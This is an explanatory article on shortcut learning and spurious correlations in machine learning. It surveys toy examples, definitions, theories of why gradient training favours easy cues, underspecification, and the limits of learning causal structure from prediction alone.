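# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in models trained on uncontrolled data

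## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and data collected for other purposes

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from hand-written rules. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from its training data and that scores well on similar data, but fails when conditions change in ways that the intended rule would handle. Shortcuts depend on spurious correlations, which are associations between an input feature and the right answer that hold in the training data but are not part of the intended task and may not hold elsewhere. Shortcuts occur in image classifiers, recommender systems and language models, and are easy to miss because models are usually tested on data similar to their training data.

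Suppose a collection contains 500 labelled photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 90% of the cows standing on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A rule that labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel is right 90% of the time. A rule based on the animal's shape is right 85% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Anyone choosing between the two would normally test both on photographs held back from the same collection, where the rule based on the ground scores five points higher.

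If the same animals are equally likely to stand on grass or sand, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. If the habitats swap, so that nine in ten cows stand on sand, it falls to 10%. The shape rule scores 85% in both cases. Combining the two features doesn't help either. If their errors are independent, the odds in the original data are 9 to 1 in favour of the background's answer and a little under 6 to 1 in favour of the shape's, so the best possible combination for that data still follows the background whenever the two disagree.

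The animal's shape is a core feature, one that the intended solution uses, and the ground is the cue that the shortcut relies on. A same-distribution test applies a rule to held-back photographs from the same collection, while a shifted test applies it where the link between cue and label has changed. The shortcut's failure is also visible in the original collection, where the background rule gets all 50 of the cows on sand wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and cue it handles worst, is therefore zero.

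The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), who also ran a version of it with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on the digit alone could beat 75%. Then they coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one batch of training images and 90% in another. An ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training images, but only 17.1% on test images where the colour matched the label 10% of the time. A network trained on the same images in grey scored about 73% on both the training and test images.

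Photographs of real animals give a messier picture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed a commercial image tagger a cow in an Alpine pasture, and it answered "cow" with near certainty. For a cow on a beach its top five labels included water and seashore but no cow. Their main experiment used 57,868 images from 20 motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations and tested it on other days at the same places and then at nine new places. It got 19% wrong at the familiar locations and 41% wrong at the new ones. A new location changes the lighting and the camera as well as the scenery, so the gap doesn't pin the blame on the background. Cropping the images down to the animals cut both error rates by more than half, to 8% and 20%, but the classifier still made more than twice as many mistakes in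 the new places. (Later papers often cite this study for a cow-versus-camel classifier. It doesn't contain one.)

Some researchers call shortcut learning Clever Hans behaviour, after a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

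### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues defined "shortcut" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), and later surveys have built on their definition. They sort decision rules into four classes, each a subset of the one before.

1. All possible rules, most of them useless.
2. Rules that get the training data right. Some of these work only on the training examples themselves, which is overfitting.
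3. Rules that also pass a same-distribution test (in the literature an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed"). This is where shortcuts sit.
4. The intended solution, which passes shifted tests too (in the literature o.o.d., "out-of-distribution").

In a toy experiment illustrating shortcut learning, researchers trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

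At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures favours one rule over another, and the network's architecture determined which one it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position in this way. The example also shows that a shifted test can only reveal reliance on a cue that someone thought to change. Moving the shapes exposes a rule based on position, but exposing a pixel-counting rule requires changing their size.

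The nesting oversimplifies by treating the intended solution as one that does well on every test, so that a same-distribution test can at worst fail to distinguish it from a shortcut. This holds for the stars and moons, where both rules score equally well and training tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn. The cows and camels are a worse case because the intended rule scores lower than the shortcut on the same-distribution test, so a developer who follows standard practice will discard it.

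### How found data became normal

All this would be a minor nuisance if people planned training data the way an experimenter plans a trial, with as many cows on sand as on grass, but mostly they don't. *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) offers a history of how that came about. It uses "shortcut" in another sense, to mean a choice engineers make to avoid a costly step. The term "design shortcut" distinguishes these choices from the rules that models learn.

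On his account, researchers spent decades trying to work out the principles behind skills such as vision and translation and then program them, roughly as rocket engineers start from physics. This approach did not produce usable systems for either skill, and from the late 1990s a growing number of researchers abandoned it and took three design shortcuts.

The most basic shortcut was to replace causal modelling with correlation. A statistical translation system of the 2000s was largely an enormous table of phrases in one language matched with phrases in another. Nobody had to explain why a sentence meant what it did, so long as the output was acceptable. But such systems need huge numbers of examples, and carefully prepared examples are expensive.

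Researchers turned to data "from the wild", such as translations and photographs that people had made for their own reasons. Since the photographs weren't taken to train models, nobody had balanced their backgrounds. Collecting more data doesn't fix this by itself. Cows graze, so a collection ten times the size will have roughly ten times as many cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expect even very large and varied datasets to contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

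One cost remained. A system that serves people has to learn whether it served them well, and asking them is slow and annoying. The remedy was implicit feedback: treating behaviour such as clicks as a sign of what the user wants. Cristianini traces it to a 1996 paper on search engines, whose designers decided not to ask users to rate the results and recorded which ones they followed instead. Their reasoning was that people saw a detailed summary of each result before clicking, so a click probably meant relevance. That is fair enough for a search engine. Recommender systems then took over the same signal, and there, Cristianini argues, a click may just as well reveal a weakness, something the user can't resist and wouldn't on reflection endorse. (Click data have other troubles too, such as people clicking on whatever is at the top.)

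Design shortcuts and learned shortcuts are connected, but either can occur without the other. Found data contain many uncontrolled cues, which make learned shortcuts more likely. However, the stars and moons data were created for the task, and the network still learned a shortcut. A recommender could also predict clicks perfectly in every country and season, without any learned shortcut, and still serve people badly because clicks were never the goal. Testing it on more clicks, whether or not their distribution had shifted, would not reveal the problem.

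Cristianini calls the resulting rework "ethical debt". Technical debt, a term Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the rework a team will owe later because it did something quickly now. Ethical debt is the rework that becomes necessary because the system harms its users. Cristianini lists lost privacy, biased decisions, manipulation, and decisions that no one can explain. He thinks these harms all come from the same choices that made the field succeed, so he doubts that engineers can fix them one at a time.

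He also makes the best case for the choices he criticises. He writes that without statistical learning, researchers would still be struggling to list rules for telling a cat from a dog. Without found data, they would have had to pay for large datasets before knowing whether these would be any use. Without implicit feedback, they would have had to rely on users who often don't know what they are looking for and dislike being asked. Nobody can rerun history to check this, and a cheaper kind of causal modelling might have turned up if more people had kept looking. But his claim has about as much support as a claim of this kind can have, because the older approach had decades and a good deal of money and still failed at exactly the tasks where the newer one then worked.

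His remedies are modest, and he expects them to reduce accuracy. Regulators could require interpretable models where people are entitled to an explanation, though he calls this unlikely. They could also certify which uses a dataset is fit for, or allow only explicit feedback where they suspect compulsive use. He was writing in October 2019, with search engines, recommender systems and spam filters in mind.

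### Spurious relative to what?

Found data have no built-in task, and a correlation in them can be spurious only once someone chooses one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore defines spurious correlations relative to a task. For a given task, some subset F_relevant of the input features F_input is relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the target, which is the thing to predict, and any input feature outside F_relevant is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

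Whether a feature is spurious depends on who specifies F_relevant and which features they include. The survey's running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. If the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, the water behind a duck is a spurious cue. But if the task is to classify the birds in the same photographs by habitat, the water is the core feature and the duck's webbed feet are spurious.

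The definition also distinguishes between spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, and those that come from sampling, as when every waterbird photo in a collection happens to carry the same photographer's signature. More careful collecting removes the signature, but the correlation with water remains unless someone deliberately looks for waterbirds on land.

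Whether a correlation is spurious does not depend on its strength. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, defined a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. The bird survey's objection is that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The signature, for example, predicts the label every time in that collection, but it is not what anyone meant by a waterbird.

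In statistics, by contrast, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because of a confounder, a third variable that influences both of the others. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that shows how much this can differ from the machine-learning meaning. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two rise and fall together although neither causes the other. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but a model that used the brightness of the night to predict the tides would do reasonably well and would continue to do so.

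Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers to see how they used the word "spurious". Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, made in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. In 104 papers the objection was that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human wouldn't use it (a paper could count more than once). These objections don't always apply together, since a cue may generalise well and still do harm, and many cues that no human would use are harmless.

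They also point out that authors who give the most popular answer, that a feature must generalise, rarely say to which data. One can imagine a world in which any given correlation breaks, so requiring a feature to generalise to all conceivable data would make every correlation spurious. Someone therefore has to specify which changes in the data count.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To detect such correlations, they propose collecting data in several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and keeping the data from each separate. Suppose Φ(X) is a summary of the input X, and Y is the label. The summary is stable if the expected label given the summary, E(Y | Φ(X) = h), is the same in every environment for each value h that they share. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture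 and 90% of those from another do, the link between "green" and "cow" is strong in both, but the difference makes it suspect. Standard practice is to shuffle all the pictures together, which destroys the evidence of that difference.

This approach assumes that spurious correlations vary between environments while relevant ones stay constant. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies text classifiers, still relies on this assumption and satisfies it by deliberately varying the strength of the spurious correlations in its training sets. Data collected for other purposes may not satisfy it. For example, if cows stand on grass equally often in every country sampled, grass will seem as stable a cue for cows as horns.

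### Cues that really do predict

A more awkward objection to talk of shortcuts is that the features in question may be good evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with an experiment on adversarial examples, images that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that a classifier then gets wrong. Many researchers had taken these errors as a sign that the classifier had fitted noise. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations changed real patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the label.

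To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each training image very slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in another class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like nonsense, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

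The network learned something useful from the alterations, which it should not have done if they were mere glitches. With wrong labels chosen at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled "cat" and the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that relied on those features would get almost every real photograph wrong, but this one scored 43.7%.

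The harsher version matters because Gabriel Goh showed that with random labels the alterations can also carry a little of the visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and replied that fixed wrong labels rule that explanation out. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that carry no learnable pattern and don't fool other models, which shows that some adversarial examples are glitches. The original team agreed and said that they had never claimed otherwise. The finding that invisible patterns exist and that networks use them still stands. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that training on data without these patterns made networks harder to fool but also less accurate on natural images.

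Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the complaint reflects a human point of view, since training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts equally well. This is right, and it means that shortcuts are not statistical errors. A shortcut can predict well in the data at hand, as the grass did nine times in ten, but it is a shortcut because it stops predicting when conditions change. The paper's own definitions also consider whether a feature stays predictive under change. With labels written as +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an opponent has made the worst change to each image from some permitted set. The invisible patterns are useful but not robustly useful.

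A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that the more accurate of two predictors can be the one that fails when conditions change. Let X₁ be a random quantity with variance 10, let Y be X₁ plus independent noise of variance 10, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Predicting Y from X₁ gives an average squared error of 10. Predicting it from X₂ gives an error of about 0.95, less than a tenth as much, and the advantage is real. But if something interferes with X₂, such as a faulty sensor that always reports a million, the predictor based on X₂ becomes useless, while the error of the one based on X₁ stays at 10.

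The risk of relying on a pattern that no human can see depends on what is likely to disrupt the pattern. A machine that sorts parts under fixed lights with a fixed camera could run for years on such a pattern. A content filter is more vulnerable because strangers choose what to send it, and some of them will look for a change that makes it fail.

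## Mathematical accounts of why training favours shortcuts

In the cows and camels example, the background predicts the label better than the animal's shape does, so no special theory is needed to explain why networks use it. But networks also rely on backgrounds when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, which is harder to explain. For example, a bird's body always shows whether it is a waterbird, yet classifiers still rely on the water behind it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, pointed out that earlier theory mostly dealt with core features that were noisy or harder to compute than the spurious cue. They showed that training can favour the cue even when the core feature is noise-free and no harder to compute.

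Most classifiers learn by gradient descent. It repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number measuring how badly the model does on the training examples. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the model outputs a number f(x), and its sign gives the predicted class. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. The usual loss for one example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins, but more and more slowly.

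### Gradient starvation

An example's effect on each weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.047 at a margin of 3, and it applies to every weight, whichever feature produced the margin. Once an easy cue has raised an example's margin from 0 to 3, the example therefore changes the core feature's weight only about a tenth as much as it did at the start.

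Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and used the term for frequent features that starve rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to strong features that starve weak ones. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just fit between the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor the standard remedies for overfitting restored the curved boundary.

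Their theorem says that if two features overlap in the examples they help to classify, making the stronger one stronger still lowers the trained network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two slightly coupled features and a linearised network, meaning one so wide that its weights hardly move and its output is nearly a linear function of them. As a check on the mechanism, they replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which uncouples the features in the linearised model. On the coloured digits, with the colours reversed at test time, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. (They tuned the penalty on the test images, so a developer who had never seen the reversed colours might do worse.)

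They also describe a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every training example right by following the arrows. They argue that learning about the arrows is harmful only because nothing then pushes the network to learn chess. Starvation can even be useful if the arrows will always be there, because ignoring everything else would protect the network from overfitting.

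Exceptions weaken the effect. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples. As the model comes to rely on the cue, the other 10% acquire negative margins, and each pulls on the weights with nearly full force. The cue's weight stops growing when the pulls from the two groups cancel out, at which point the cue contributes a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. The total pull on the core feature is then 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. With 1% exceptions it falls to 0.02, and with 0.1% to 0.002. Starvation therefore slows learning of the core feature moderately when exceptions are common and nearly stops it when they are very rare.

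LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved the full-stop case for a small network without linearising it. Each example in their data is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third entry is the cue, which matches the label in all but a small share of examples, and the remaining entries are noise. The network has two layers, both trained by ordinary gradient descent on random batches.

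At first the two features grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the cue starts with a large lead. The margins the cue has produced then suppress the growth of the core feature. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and to zero on those where it disagrees, even though the network has seen roughly enough data to learn the intended rule if there had been no cue.

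The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. For a fixed share, simulations and an idealised single-neuron analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the core feature eventually overtakes the cue. In the idealised analysis, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so overtaking the cue can take a long time. In a simulated run with 100 entries and 10% exceptions, the core feature stayed heavily suppressed. With more exceptions, some neurons picked it up after about 500 steps, while others kept the cue.

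This division of labour lends some support to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which assumes that networks contain separate subnetworks for different features and treats training as a competition between them. In that model, features that explain more of the variance in the data have an early advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the condition for the cue to get ahead in a linearised network as β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and α is how often the cue agrees with the label. When α is 0.9, a cue just over 25% stronger than the core feature is enough.

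### Strong signals and small weights

Strength matters even if no feature starts with an advantage. Suppose that in every training example the core feature equals the label y and the cue equals 5y, so both predict the label perfectly. A linear model with weights w_s on the cue and w_c on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1 if 5w_s + w_c = 1. Of the many pairs of weights that satisfy this, the pair with the smallest sum of squares is w_s = 5/26 and w_c = 1/26, so the cue supplies 5 × 5/26 = 25/26 of the output. The cue's scale counts twice, because a larger feature gets a larger weight and that weight then multiplies a larger number. If the cue reverses, the output becomes −24/26 of what it should be, so the model is wrong and almost as confident as before.

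Gradient descent finds this solution without an explicit penalty on large weights. If both weights start at zero, each step changes them in the ratio 5 to 1, so they stay in that ratio. More generally, if a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges, up to overall scale, to the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

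Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two senses in which a feature can be "strong". Predictivity is how often the feature, used alone, gives the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature, which depends on factors such as its scale or the number of pixels it occupies. They generated data with a core feature of 90% predictivity and a cue whose predictivity and scale they could vary, then compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the cue's scale was large enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. With a cue of 85% predictivity and 64 times the scale, this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

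The same thing happened with pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. A standard image network relied on the circle when it was four times the size of the square, even though the circle's colour was the less reliable guide. This is one reason networks so often rely on the background instead of the animal, since the background covers more of the picture.

Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, which seems to contradict the 25/26 example. The results differ because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so no rule gets every training example right. In that case, a linear model with plenty of data learns weights that compensate for each feature's scale. Scale matters when many solutions fit the training data perfectly and the training method determines which one the model learns.

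Hermann and colleagues go further and call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. Their proof is weak support for this claim, and their experiments are better evidence. The proof concerns very wide two-layer networks, assumes little variation within each class, and replaces the network's true mathematical form with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the measured sensitivities to the two features are identical up to the eighth derivative and differ only at the ninth.

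Developers often add an explicit penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, because it tends to improve accuracy on new data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, showed that this penalty can also make a linear regression model rely more on a spurious cue. In their set-up, the label depends only on the core feature and noise, and the cue is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance on the cue, they keep the cue from one example, swap in an unrelated core feature, and check whether the prediction still follows the original label. With no penalty and more examples than weights, the expected reliance is zero. With a penalty it is positive, and around the penalty that performs best on test data from the same distribution, a larger penalty increases reliance on the cue. The usual way of tuning a model therefore gives up some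 robustness for accuracy. The theorem assumes normally distributed data, but experiments on coloured digits and small photographs followed the same pattern.

### How exceptions lose their force

Adding one example in which the cue is −5y rules out the 25/26 solution, because the weights must then satisfy both 5w_s + w_c ≥ 1 and −5w_s + w_c ≥ 1. The smallest weights that do so are w_s = 0 and w_c = 1, so the model ignores the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that this holds in the simplest version of the cow and camel problem, however strong the correlation. Real classifiers still use the background, so the simple version must leave out something that leads them to do so.

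This account leaves out that larger sets of examples are harder to separate. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear model needs larger weights to classify digits or photographs from the core features alone as the number of images grows. They treated this as a fact about such data and didn't explain it. A model can therefore classify every image by shape, which takes large weights, or use the background for most images and shape for the few exceptions, which takes smaller ones. They call this a geometric skew.

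Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples by shape. They proved that, with the cue scaled to ±1, its weight in the max-margin solution lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the cue shifts the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

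A model can also use incidental detail to fit the training examples where a shortcut fails. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another was a cue ten times larger that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model got every training example right, but scored below 40% on a test where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, it did no better than chance on the test.

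The model used the cue for the majority and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Memorisation works because weights built from the noise in the exceptions change the margins of those examples by an amount that grows with the number of noise inputs, d. For any other example the noise mostly cancels, and the change grows only with √d. Puli and colleagues proved that, if the cue is large enough and the exceptions few enough, the max-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the core feature, even with fewer weights than training examples. They also proved that, in the same setting, any linear model that gives every example an equal margin must use the core feature alone, and they proposed training losses that encourage equal margins.

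Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that linear networks can prefer the cue even when the loss controls margins. They model the data as clusters, with large clusters for examples that follow the cue and small ones for exceptions. With squared-error loss and cluster centres at right angles to one another, the weight in the direction of a cluster has size πμ/(σ² + πμ²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the average spread within clusters. If μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, and one holding 5% gets 0.09. With no spread, both would get a weight of 1, so cluster size affects the weights only when examples within a cluster vary, as real photographs do.

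Limited training time is another cause, separate from memorising. At the start of training, every example has equal influence on the gradient, so the first steps increase the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. Later steps could reverse this, but the gradients have shrunk by then. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew. They proved that the cue's share of a linear model's output falls only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time, even when the max-margin solution ignores the cue. Halving this share requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

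To isolate this effect in nonlinear networks, they started with a balanced set of images and duplicated those that followed the cue until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the geometry of the data, but the networks relied on the cue more than when the set was balanced. They also showed that linear models on tasks this simple rely on the cue only when at least one of the two skews is present. They don't claim this for deep networks on harder tasks.

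### Bigger models and more data

If a model keeps its shortcut by memorising exceptions, a model with more capacity to memorise should do worse on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by training networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. They gave rare groups extra weight in the loss, so each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. This error rose above 60% for wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly, even though their average error fell.

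Without extra weight on rare examples, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so small models are not naturally free of shortcuts. Larger size can undo the benefit of the extra weight, which works by increasing the training loss for mistakes on rare examples. A model that has memorised those examples makes no mistakes on them in training.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. In one of their simulations, 300 of the 3,000 examples are exceptions to a nearly noise-free spurious cue. The core feature is noisier, and the best rule based on it gets about 16% of the examples wrong, or about 480. A model that uses the cue therefore has fewer examples to memorise. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples until the groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group, as expected under this account.

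Their theorem covers a linear model with one core feature, one cue and many noise inputs, under the extreme condition that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. The worst-group error is then at least two thirds with enough noise inputs, but can be below a quarter with none. Bombari and Mondelli connect model size to shortcuts differently, by showing that a network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like linear regression with an additional weight penalty whose size depends on the number of parameters.

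More data can push in the other direction. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones or instead of them, by treating learning as compression. One can send someone the labels of a dataset by sending a rule and then a list of corrections. The best rule makes the total message shortest.

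Correcting the errors of a 90% accurate cue takes about 0.47 bits per example. If a perfect rule based on shape takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the cue does, it gives a shorter total description after about 21,000 examples. For a 99% accurate cue, this takes about 124,000 examples. A larger collection of photographs contains more cows on sand, and correcting for those exceptions eventually takes enough bits to make shape worth learning.

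On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that as the dataset grew, neural networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But in some ranges of dataset size, more data also made complicated cues from the surroundings useful for compression, even though they were no more reliable than the simple ones, and a smaller dataset gave a more robust model.

### Underspecification

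Sometimes neither the training data nor test data from the same distribution favours one rule over another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns may then depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

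They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. For example, β = 0.7 with D = 2 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20 days. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first implies that about 5% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second about 48%. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help, so a forecaster needs outside information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

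D'Amour and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with random first-layer weights. Two networks that differ only in those weights have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple the error of one while barely affecting the other. The proof applies to this simplified type of network, so they used experiments to study larger networks.

They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They also made 100 versions of a language model that judges how similar two sentences are, by pretraining five models and fine-tuning each one 20 times.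 All 100 were about equally accurate, but the correlation between the gender a model associated with each occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

This complicates the earlier accounts, which suggest that training leads predictably to the easiest cue, but the size of the variation helps to reconcile the two. Pixelation cut the image classifiers' average accuracy by 56 points to 19.7%, so the weakness that all 50 copies shared was far larger than the differences between them. The seed mattered much more for the language models, although even the least affected version had picked up some of the association. Every training run should learn a cue that is much easier than its rivals, but chance matters more when several cues are about equally easy. Retraining with a few different seeds and then running a shifted test is an easy way to find out which case applies.

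## Whether prediction alone can yield a causal model

Early case counts fit both a fast-spreading, short illness and a slow-spreading, long one, so a forecaster needs outside information to choose between them. Data can likewise fit either direction of cause and effect. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 80% of the time. X could be a coin flip that Y matches with probability 0.8, or Y could be the coin flip and X the variable that matches it. Either way, both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each kind of mismatch makes up 10%.

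The difference appears when someone sets X to 1, which researchers call an intervention and write as do(X = 1). If X causes Y, then Y is now 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, the probability stays at 0.5 because setting X doesn't affect Y. A causal model has to give the correct probability after the intervention, while a predictor only needs how often Y is 1 when X happens to be 1, which is 80% in both cases.

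A hidden common cause would also fit the data. If X and Y each copy an unseen coin flip with probability 0.887, they agree 80% of the time, and setting X would again have no effect on Y. If there is both a hidden cause and a direct effect of X on Y, the data allow a range of answers. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the cases where X was already 1, which are the 40% where Y was also 1 and the 10% where Y was 0. In the other half, X was 0, and the data don't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. The probability that Y = 1 after the intervention could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and no number of further observations would narrow that range.

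This matters for shortcuts because someone may start setting X at random after a model has learned to predict Y from it. The model's accuracy then stays at 80% if X causes Y, but drops to 50% if Y causes X. Settling for correlation, the design shortcut that Cristianini described, does not reduce accuracy before then.

Extra assumptions can sometimes reveal which of two variables is the cause. If the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent, non-Gaussian noise, the residuals will look independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on the cause. But the analyst has to supply those assumptions. More generally, the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

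### Causal facts in text

Language models answer many causal questions correctly, even though they learn mainly by predicting the next word and the theorem seems to rule out causal knowledge in such models. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains this by pointing out that text contains the conclusions of other people's causal research. A reader can learn from an encyclopedia that higher altitude causes lower temperature, without working it out from measurements and assumptions.

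They illustrate this with a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel laureates per head, for which national wealth is a likely common cause. In their toy version, a coin flip decides whether a country is rich. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a third coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. Making a country eat more chocolate would not change its one-in-four chance of having many laureates. A model trained only on the consumption and prize figures could not predict this, but a model whose training data includes the statement "wealth drives both" could answer correctly.

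Zečević and colleagues call such patterns "correlations of causal facts". They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training loss. Proving this would require identifying where the facts in the training data came from, showing that the right answers also minimise the loss, and showing that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or close to it, and tested the third.

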